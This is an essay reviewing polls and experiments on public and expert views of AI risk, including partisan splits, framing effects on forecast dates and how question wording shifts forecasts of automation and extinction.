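Differences in values can explain much of the disagreement about policy. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September poll in which 63 percent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead. Two people can both put the risk at 5 percent and disagree about slowing down because only one of them sees a Chinese lead as a greater danger.

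The same difference appears in views on international cooperation. A May poll by Fox News (2026) found that about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about the same share of Republicans wanted it to act alone. The parties were only six points apart on prioritising the public interest.

Unbiased reasoning could also explain the reversal in confidence in the government. A Democrat who wants strict rules can reasonably expect fewer of them from a president who opposes slowing AI down. Some respondents may just have expressed approval or disapproval of Trump, but researchers can't distinguish their survey answers from those of people who thought about regulation.

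Republicans' concern about AI fell as Trump and the AI companies grew closer, probably in part because voters followed their party's leaders. But this influence has limits, since most Republicans still want more regulation. Following leaders explains even less about Democrats' opinions because, as Rothschild points out, Democratic leaders had no common position on AI for voters to follow. Democratic voters may instead have been reacting against Trump and the technology executives who support him.

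Identity protection seems most likely to affect expectations about national job losses. As Kahan's argument implies, supporters of different parties differ in these expectations and hardly at all in how they judge the risk to their own jobs. But people also know more about their own jobs than about the economy, so they have less need to rely on their political views when judging that risk.

Arntz and colleagues found a left–right gap in 2019, before American parties had taken clear positions on AI. The gap therefore probably came from broader beliefs about markets and inequality. Such differences in prior beliefs can look like identity protection.

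Arntz and colleagues also tested whether information changes people's expectations by telling some respondents that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, citing a study of robots in 17 countries. This reduced worry about national unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations on average, mainly among people who had been pessimistic about the future value of human work. The effect was somewhat larger in the United States than in Germany, although Americans' expectations were more closely tied to ideology. If Americans had been defending these beliefs to protect an identity, they would probably have been harder to persuade. This evidence is indirect, however, because it compares countries rather than the American left and right.

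The polls support explanations based on values and trust in the current government more strongly than those based on identity protection. Trump's softer remarks about AI risk later in the autumn make it possible to test the influence of leaders. If Republicans take their views from him, for whatever reason, their concern should rise faster than Democrats' in polls that repeat the September questions.

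## Experiments that bring a future risk closer

Telling people that AI will replace workers sooner does not seem to make them more worried or more willing to support government action. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to put people out of work, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the text, machine learning and robotics could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The fourth group read nothing about dates.

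Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on several policies. Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally increase concern about job loss, nor did they increase support for limits on automation, government-funded retraining or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those participants were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy were no different. The results appeared in The Journal of Politics, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reproduces the abstract.

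Zhang had reached a similar conclusion in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). In three experiments, making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies that prepare workers for it.

UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss. This doesn't show that a distant date is more alarming than a near one. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups was about 0.11 standard deviations. An increase of 0.12 would then be significant, while a nearly identical increase of 0.10 would not. The press release also says people were slightly more anxious when the timeline was shorter, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

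The result is a problem for the simple idea that people neglect AI because it seems far away, but not for construal level theory, which doesn't predict that near dangers worry people more. It is odd regardless of either idea, because someone who was 50 in 2024 will be 86 in 2060. A forecast for 2060 should hardly affect how they feel about their own job, so if they believed what they read, a forecast for 2026 should have worried them far more.

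### Whether readers believed the early date

Many readers may simply not have believed that AI would replace nurses within two years. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, though they did not test this. The effect of a forecast on worry depends on two things:

increase in worry = how far people believe the forecast × how much it would worry them if they fully believed it

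Suppose a forecast for 2026 would raise a reader's worry by 60 points on a 100-point scale if fully believed, and a forecast for 2060 would raise it by 10. The reader gives the first a 10 percent chance of being right and the second a 60 percent chance. Weighted by those chances, each forecast raises worry by 6 points. The date then appears to make no difference, even though the earlier forecast would raise worry six times as much as the later one if the reader fully believed both.

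There is indirect evidence that the early date seemed implausible. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If the public was still that doubtful in 2026, few people in 2024 can have thought AI was about to replace software engineers.

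People can also react to the same date in opposite ways. Someone who already expected AI to take their job by 2030 should find 2060 reassuring, while someone who had never thought about it may find it alarming. If both are in the same group, their reactions partly cancel out. Arntz and colleagues observed something similar when they gave people general information about automation, which moved demand for policy in opposite directions depending on what people already believed about the future of work.

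To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to ask participants what date they expect before giving them a forecast, and afterwards ask how likely the forecast is to be right. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) shows that asking for expected dates is feasible. It reports a 2024 survey in which 1,026 Swedes answered questions about whether and when AI would bring developments such as a major rise in unemployment and machines that can do every type of job as well as humans.

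The earliest date has arrived, and the forecast has only partly come true. Wilkins's *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work* describes a 2026 poll in which one in five full-time American workers said AI had taken over parts of their job. But in Dixon's survey that summer, very few said they had lost a job to AI. Readers who doubted in 2024 that AI would soon replace teachers and nurses were right, even if they underestimated how fast the technology would improve.

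If the experiment were repeated with 2028 as its earliest date, people might find the forecast more believable, because AI systems can now do much of a programmer's work. Or they might trust it less, because they remember that the mass layoffs were supposed to have happened already. The 2024 result shows how Americans reacted to a two-year forecast when most of them had little reason to believe it, so it is a poor guide to how they would react today.

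### Moving the date of climate change

Researchers have spent much longer trying to make climate change feel closer, with mixed results. One of the better-controlled attempts is *Climate Change From a Distance*, by Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019). In 2015, they showed students in Perth a video of rainfall declining across a map of Western Australia. They varied only the years given in the video and in a message after it, so that severe drought set in by 2014, 2050 or 2085. They then gave each student ten one-dollar coins and the chance to donate some to a local conservation charity.

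The students gave about six dollars on average. The date had no detectable effect on how much they gave, how distant climate change felt to them, or how abstractly they thought. If anything, students who saw the drought as already under way gave less, though this could be chance.

This result is tentative. Only about 90 students saw each date, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. All the students also read that "climate change is happening now", whatever date they saw, which must have weakened the contrast. They also felt fairly close to climate change already, with an average distance of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

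Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made a date feel closer without changing any forecast. In 2010, participants marked the year 2020 on a line that began in the present and ended in either 2025 or 2085. People who used the longer line, where 2020 is near the beginning, felt closer to 2020, and people who felt closer reported more environmentally friendly behaviour. The effects were small, and other experiments with dates have found no effect or the opposite one. But the method would suit research on AI, because participants don't have to believe an implausible prediction.

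Nearness may also change the reasons behind people's judgments rather than the judgments themselves. In the two experiments in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, participants who thought of climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism about it when judging the risk and deciding whether to support action, while those who thought of it as near relied more on their fear. Someone who doubts the science but is frightened by floods should therefore become more supportive as climate change seems closer, and someone who accepts the science but feels no fear could become less supportive. In a group that contains both, average support may not change.

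The pattern for fear appeared when the researchers used participants' self-reported fear, but not when they tried to make some participants more afraid than others. People who already fear climate change probably differ from others in many ways, and one of those differences, rather than fear itself, may explain the pattern.

If the same thing happens with AI, an early date will affect people differently depending on whether their feelings match their opinions. It would increase worry in people who consider the warnings exaggerated but feel uneasy around chatbots, and reduce it in those who find the arguments convincing but have never felt afraid.

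The largest test of climate messages gives more support to making the risk feel closer. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 interventions in 63 countries. According to *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, the study had 59,440 participants, and an intervention that made climate change feel closer did more than any other to strengthen the belief that it threatens society. But the intervention that most increased policy support made people feel connected to future generations. Both effects were small, around 2 or 3 percent.

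A connection to future generations could also count as a form of closeness, since it reduces social distance. But it may work by giving people a sense of duty towards their descendants, which is a reason to support a policy even if they still think the danger is far away.

### Telling workers about their own occupation

Researchers can also bring a risk closer by telling people how it applies to them. For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) surveyed 3,012 employed Germans in the spring of 2022. Each participant picked their occupation from a list of more than 4,000 and guessed what share of its core tasks machines could do. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the figure from a German government research institute, whose experts had reviewed each occupation's tasks.

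Two-thirds of participants had guessed too low. Those in the most automatable occupations were furthest off, with a median guess of 30 percent when the median official figure was 75. Workers in safer occupations guessed 20 percent, and the figure was 25. People whose jobs carried very different risks thus made similar guesses, which correlated only weakly with the official figures (0.2).

Without the information, people put the automatable share of their own work about 25 points below the institute's figure for their occupation. The information narrowed the gap to about 18 points. The remaining gap looks like comparative optimism, but the institute's figure assumes that people spend equal time on each core task. Their estimates could be right if most of them spend more time on the tasks that machines can't do.

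Informed participants' concern about their future at work rose by 0.10 standard deviations overall and by 0.16 among those in highly automatable occupations. Those in highly automatable occupations rated their chance of taking a further training course within two years 4.6 percentage points higher and their chance of retraining for a new occupation 5.2 points higher. They were also willing to give up slightly more of their wages while they trained. But these were intentions, and informed participants were no more likely than others to open the information about courses and funding at the end of the survey.

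The information did not change participants' views on policy. In the group without it, 62.5 percent supported compulsory training for people whose occupations are changing. The information also did not change how many expected the need for training to grow among employees in general (66 percent) or in their own occupation (50 percent).

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) found almost the opposite in the United States. They asked 4,284 workers and jobseekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35 percent. They then told half of the participants the average risk for their occupation and how it compared with their own estimate.

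Participants who received bad news favoured more redistribution, such as higher taxes and a larger basic income. A figure 100 points above someone's own estimate raised this preference by 0.22 standard deviations. When the figure was at least 50 points higher, people also rated their chance of joining or staying in a union 9 points higher, but they were no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Good news had little effect on these responses, though it seemed to reduce support for government training and income programmes.

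The figures were the average guesses of other workers in a 2020 survey, not measurements of risk. Some participants read that the figures came from expert economists at Oxford, who had analysed the survey, and others read that they came from people in similar jobs. The effect on redistribution was about twice as large in the second group. This would fit with socially closer sources being more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance.

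Fear and policy views are much more strongly related in an ordinary survey than in the experiment. Among participants who received no information, those who were sure they would lose their job wanted people to pay about a third of their income in tax, on average, while those with no fear wanted less than 15 percent. In the experiment, news that was 100 points worse than expected raised the preferred rate by only 1.9 points, about a tenth of that difference. Participants probably didn't believe the figures completely. Even so, most of the relationship in the survey probably comes from other differences between fearful and confident workers, such as their income or politics.

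The German and American results may differ because participants received different information. People who learn that a machine could do three-quarters of their tasks might want to learn new ones, while people who learn that they are likely to lose their job within ten years might want protection. The policy questions also differed. Compulsory training requires workers to take part, whereas redistribution gives money to people who lose their jobs.

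How researchers analyse the answers also matters. About 45 percent of the informed Americans received good news, and across the whole informed group the figure averaged only 2.4 points above people's own estimates. At 0.22 standard deviations per 100 points, news of that size should change the average preference by about 0.005 standard deviations, which is too small for any survey to detect. Golin and Rauh found the effect because they had asked for each person's estimate beforehand. Menon and Zhang's experiment could have missed a similar effect if its dates were earlier than some people expected and later than others did.

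Personal and societal judgments also seem to change separately. Golin and Rauh cite a 2022 study by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed people's expectations for the economy, but not their expectations for their own occupation or their views on policy. In Germany, information about people's own occupation made them more concerned about themselves but did not change their expectations for employees in general. A campaign to persuade people that a national danger also affects them may therefore need to describe their own work.

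### Writing oneself into the future

A story can make a risk feel closer than a statistic does if the reader is its main character. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that helps people write such stories. A participant first answers questions about their life. The system uses the answers to write an opening scene in which a policy has failed and to work out how the failure might affect that person. The participant then continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore. Participants accepted about one suggestion in six. They supplied the story's thoughts and feelings, and the system added mostly physical detail.

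The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. One group spent six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist doctor they needed, caused by government cuts to grants for training specialists. A second group read a professionally written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. The rest used the same writing system as the first group, but wrote about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment had 894 participants and the same design, but the first group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life, and the story given to the second group was also about an attack on satellites.

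The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the personal stories changed people's answers than each alternative did. "Closeness" is how relevant the issue felt to people's own lives and how easily they could imagine its effects.

| Topic and comparison | Closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
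| Satellite security, compared with reading a story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Closeness increased by almost the same amount for both topics, but attitudes changed far more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and people's ideology predicted their attitudes to it better. In the science funding experiment, attitudes changed mainly among people who had said they knew little about the subject, and the effect was close to zero among the others.

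Part of the difference may come from the questions each experiment asked. One of the two questions about science funding asked how much people had benefited from American science over the past decade, and a story about a future wait for a doctor gives no reason to change that answer. The satellite experiment's seven questions were better suited to detecting a change because they included whether spending should rise and whether people would vote against a candidate who cut it. Spending preferences alone were 0.51 standard deviations higher than after the written story.

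The gains in closeness are real, but they are partly a product of the design, because people who have just spent six minutes imagining how funding cuts would affect them will naturally agree that they can imagine it. Participants answered immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the feeling lasts for a week. The study also tested the system as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the personal details and how much from the act of writing.

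Participants' comments show how vivid detail can backfire. The 14-month wait was among the things people most often praised and most often criticised, because it helped some picture the problem but struck others as unrealistic. Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. One admitted to thinking more about how the cuts affected their own life than about how the country pays for science.

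### What may carry over to AI

Neither topic was a risk from AI, but the two results suggest how people might respond to stories about AI risks. AI's effect on jobs is often in the news, and Democrats and Republicans already disagree about it. A personal story about losing one's job to AI would probably make the issue feel closer but change few opinions on regulation, as with science funding. A story about a narrower risk might have more effect, as with satellites. Few people have an opinion on what should happen when an AI agent that orders a hospital's medicines makes a mistake, and many may not realise that they could depend on such an agent.

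The satellite stories worked partly by revealing such dependencies. In about a third of the positive comments, people said they had discovered how much they relied on satellites, for example to pay by card. The stories informed people as well as making the risk feel closer, and someone who learns that their pharmacy would close in an outage has a good reason to care more about preventing one. But a vivid story doesn't make an outage more likely, and the same technique could make an invented danger feel just as close.

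An AI system that helps people write about AI's dangers might also have side effects. When Haslberger and colleagues had people use ChatGPT for a few short tasks, the participants became less likely to call AI a serious threat. A helpful writing assistant could likewise reassure people about AI while the story was meant to alarm them. Comparing them with people who used the same system to write about something irrelevant would control for this. In the two experiments, people who disliked AI responded to the stories about as much as everyone else, so distrust of the tool may not be a serious obstacle. Stories about extinction or loss of control would be harder to use, since few people can picture a normal day on which either happens.

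### Why policy views change less

It is usually easier to change how close a risk feels than to change people's policy views, although satellite security is an exception and a date alone may change neither. One reason is that supporting a policy requires more than concern about the risk. A worker can feel sure that AI threatens their job and still oppose a limit on automation because they think it wouldn't work, don't trust the government to run it or don't want to pay for it. Some participants in the satellite experiment complained that their story never explained how better security could have prevented the attack.

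Policy views can change more when people hear an argument about the policy itself. For example, the pessimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment increased support for political intervention. Golin and Rauh cite a 2021 experiment by Jeffrey in which people became more supportive of redistribution after reading about automation in terms of fairness. Policy views can also change without an increase in fear. Haslberger's participants did not become more afraid for their own jobs after using ChatGPT, but they became more supportive of progressive social policies.

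Researchers could test this explanation by asking all participants to write about losing their job to an AI system, and asking only half to add a scene in which a retraining programme finds them a new job. If support for retraining rises only among those who add the scene, participants in the earlier experiments needed but lacked a reason to think that the policy would help.

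## Forecasts that change with the wording of the question

AI experts' forecasts also change with the wording of a question, sometimes by decades. The best evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a survey of AI researchers that was the largest of its kind at the time. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals the year before. The team often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so the survey also tests the effect of wording.

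### Every task or every occupation

One group forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another forecast "full automation of labor", defined as when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines can do the whole job without human help, at a lower cost and to a higher standard than people can. Both groups were to consider feasibility rather than adoption by companies, and to ignore work that requires a human by its nature, such as serving on a jury.

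Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 when the question was about every task, and in 2116 when it was about every occupation.

These dates should nearly coincide, because an occupation consists of tasks. A nurse takes blood pressure, gives injections and calms frightened patients, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can do all of these. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than full automation of tasks:

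P(every occupation by year t) ≥ P(every task by year t)

Machines could become able to do every occupation slightly before they can do every task, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet the researchers' forecasts put the automation of all occupations 69 years after the automation of all tasks, and two earlier surveys with the same questions found similar gaps.

| Survey | Every task (50 percent chance) | Every occupation (50 percent chance) | Difference |
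|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. The wording alone may cause it, or researchers may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they are. The question about tasks was also the only one to include the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so researchers may have allowed for wars or bans on research when answering the others.

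That assumption is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The forecast for tasks reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047, so it was perhaps 30 percent in 2037. The forecast for occupations was only 10 percent in 2037. Possible disruption could explain that difference by itself only if researchers thought there was a two-thirds chance that some disaster would stop progress within 14 years.

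The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before forecasting full automation, the occupations group forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Full automation requires automating even the hardest job, and these respondents had just considered which job that was. Someone who is asked about "every task" may picture an ordinary office task instead. Researchers could test this by asking people to name the hardest task before they forecast when machines will do them all.

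### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the kind of number they asked for. Half of the researchers received probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and gave the number of years within which the event was that likely to happen. The other half received periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that the event would happen within each.

Researchers gave later forecasts when asked how likely something was within a given number of years than when asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability. For machines that can do every task, those who supplied years reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years, while those who supplied probabilities reached it after 34. The two forms should produce the same curve, because someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance within 17 years should put the chance within 20 years a little above 50 percent. The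 other questions about timing showed the same tendency, as did the surveys in 2016 and 2022.

One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 50 percent suggests that it will. Respondents could answer "never", but only by rejecting the premise. When asked for the probability by a given date, a person with vague doubts can write a low number.

This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the main forecast between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues could still detect that shift because they used the same mixture of wordings both times. Comparing two surveys with different wordings could easily have hidden a real shift or produced a false one.

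The format of a probability can matter even more than the choice between years and probabilities. In one survey, college graduates put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent. When researchers asked for odds instead and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median answer was 1 in 15 million. The examples may have corrected careless answers, or pulled answers down towards the odds of a lightning strike. Either way, few of the graduates can have had a firm estimate in mind before they saw the question. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to working with numbers.

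### Where forecasts stood in 2026

The 2023 dates reflect what researchers believed about a year after ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the panel made forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a highly skilled professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under this definition, the system can cost up to five times as much as human labour.

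The median expert date was 2050 and the median superforecaster date was 2047, but these dates answer a conditional question. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and gave 2050 as the middle date if that happened. To find the year by which AGI is as likely as not, we need the point at which the conditional chance is 62.5 percent:

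0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50

The experts' conditional chance of AGI was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so their unconditional chance passes 50 percent in the late 2050s. A headline that gives 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not would be about seven years too early.

The difference from 2023, when the corresponding date was 2047, also doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. The panel contains different people, including economists and policy researchers, and its definition is in most respects easier to meet because it leaves out physical work. On a question that the institute did repeat, the average expert forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.20 points on a ten-level scale between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and the average superforecaster forecast rose by 0.39. Both surveys also came before AI's largest successes in mathematics.

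### What AI has done since

Experts have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. An AI system reached that level in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave 24.6 percent.

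Researchers in the 2023 survey also got the order of achievements wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. By late 2026, AI had done both of the mathematical tasks many times.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help solve one. The median answer for 2030 was about 20 percent in both groups, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, as Live Science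 reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, AI also contributed to a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

Even so, forecasters who gave almost no chance to 2027 will probably be right. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A proof published in September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028. For this reason, Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in the article, gave 2027 only a 2 percent chance, but he gave 2030 a 40 percent chance. A reader who took "solved" in its everyday sense could mistake the 2 percent for a judgment about how soon AI would do the mathematics.

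The forecasting website Metaculus (2024) asked a similar question but required the AI to be "operating independently" and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. At one point the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035. The same proof would resolve both questions, but possibly years apart.

Forecasts about software have also become outdated quickly. When the panel's 2026 survey opened, AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured a new model at 3.1 hours.

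Forecasters are sometimes too cautious about technology and sometimes too optimistic. In the 2022 tournament they were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. AI researchers have also been too optimistic at times. For 15 of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 2023 forecast was further away.

### Lists that raise a probability

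Unpacking means replacing a general description of an event with a list of its parts, which often raises the probability people give it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). People judge descriptions rather than events, and each description has a certain amount of "support", which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s stands for support, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

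P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A list brings to mind possibilities that a general label does not, so people judge the listed possibilities more likely in total. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students gave an average estimate of 58 percent for the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent.

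Suppose that for one forecaster "AI causes a catastrophe by 2050" has a support of 5 and "AI does not cause a catastrophe by 2050" has a support of 95. The forecaster gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance. Someone then lists four routes to catastrophe: an engineered virus (with a support of 4), an attack on power grids (3), a war started by automated weapons (3) and loss of control over an AI system (3). The total is now 13:

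13 / (13 + 95) = 12 percent

The estimate has more than doubled, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. Whoever writes the question can also lower the estimate by listing ways a catastrophe might be avoided, such as better safeguards, strict laws or slower progress. If that list raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 95 to 150, the estimate falls to 13 / 163, or 8 percent.

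Any of the three figures could be wrong. Five percent may be too low because the forecaster forgot about viruses, and 12 percent may be too high because the forecaster gave each route a few extra points for being easy to imagine. Later experiments also found that listing unusual examples can lower the probability people give to the whole event, perhaps because the examples make it seem unlikely.

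### Stories that seem likelier than they can be

The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. It breaks a basic rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A happens) ≤ P(A)

In a 1982 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though relations would be suspended in every case where both events happened.

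Each analyst in this experiment saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The second group may reasonably have given higher estimates because the question reminded them of Poland. If so, the first group's estimate was too low because they had overlooked an important way for relations to break down. Detailed stories and lists can thus both mislead because people do not think of all the ways a general event could happen.

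A story about AI shows how quickly details reduce a probability. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that by 2035 an AI system copies itself outside its company's control. If it does, there is a 30 percent chance that it gains access to a power grid, and if it gains access, a 25 percent chance that it causes a national blackout:

0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.03

Each step sounds possible, and together they make a convincing story, which is partly why vivid scenarios appeal to people who want to persuade others. The whole story has a 3 percent chance of happening. "AI causes a national blackout by 2035" must be at least that likely, because it also includes blackouts caused by criminals using AI or by a faulty AI system at the power company.

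The wording of the question may have affected experts' forecasts in Grace and colleagues' survey. Some researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet 51 percent of those asked about the second event gave it at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 47 percent of those asked about the first.

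With groups of about 660 and 1,320 respondents, a difference of four points could be chance. But even identical answers from the two groups would be strange, because they would imply no chance of extinction through deliberate misuse. The small difference also had a large effect on the median, the figure usually reported. The median was 5 percent for the general event and 10 percent for the narrower one, because people favour round numbers and the two shares fall on either side of half.

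The Swedish survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* found a similar result for the public. About 34 percent of respondents expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines that humans cannot control, but only 28 percent expected computers or robots that can do every type of job as well as humans. So at least one in twenty expected the first without the second. These answers can be consistent, because a superintelligent machine could still be unable to do some manual jobs. But they do suggest that some people accept a familiar story about AI more readily than the abilities it seems to require.

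### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public, at least on general questions. In Pew's surveys from 2024, 56 percent of experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Sixty-four percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of experts. The experts were also more optimistic for themselves than for the country, with 76 percent expecting AI to benefit them personally. The size of that gap is uncertain because the two questions were worded differently.

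Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts about 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable 15 of the scenarios were. On the whole, experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave less weight to risk, relative to benefit, when judging whether a scenario was desirable. The two groups agreed fairly well about AI diagnosing diseases and about criminals using it, but disagreed about AI deciding court cases or making political decisions. Each scenario had only about 25 expert ratings on average, too few to measure the gap between the groups precisely for any single scenario.

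Knowledge could explain part of the gap. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted far more accurately than a sample of the educated public. But knowing more about AI does not always make people less worried. Grace and colleagues note that in a 2023 Harris poll, voters who had tried AI were less concerned than those who had not. AI researchers, who have more experience than either group, were about as concerned as the voters who had not tried AI.

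Experts also depend on AI for income and status, but this does not seem to be the main reason for their optimism. Most superforecasters do not work in AI, yet they were more optimistic than experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. Seventy percent of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 58 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public. Superforecasters may share other advantages with experts, such as education and secure jobs, so personal circumstances could still have a more general effect.

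The gap between experts and the public also depends on the topic. In the same survey, 73 percent of experts and 49 percent of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68 percent of experts and 67 percent of the public thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Experts are evidently not optimistic about everything to do with AI, and they have no special knowledge of relationships. Similarly, Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers and the public were about equally concerned about misinformation.

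More specific questions do not always bring the groups' answers closer, as the scenarios about courts and politics show. That disagreement is probably partly about values. An expert and a retired teacher could agree on how often an AI judge would make mistakes and still disagree about whether a machine should send people to prison.

Two surveys of the public can differ by more than experts and the public do. Forty-two percent of the institute's public sample expected AI to have a positive impact over 20 years, compared with 16 percent of Pew's respondents in February 2026. That 26-point gap is larger than the institute's 16-point gap between experts and the public. The institute's participants may be unusual because they had agreed to take repeated surveys about AI, and the two surveys also asked different questions. To measure the gap between experts and the public, researchers must at least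 ask both groups the same question.

### What a forecaster can do

Forecasters can check their answers by considering both a year and a probability. Someone who thinks an event has an even chance of happening by 2040 can also estimate how likely it is by 2035 and by 2045. If the probability falls as the date gets later, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The 17-year difference in the researchers' survey is strong evidence that asking the question only one way can mislead, but nobody appears to have tested whether reconciling the two kinds of answer makes forecasts about AI more accurate. Combining different people's forecasts has been shown to improve accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

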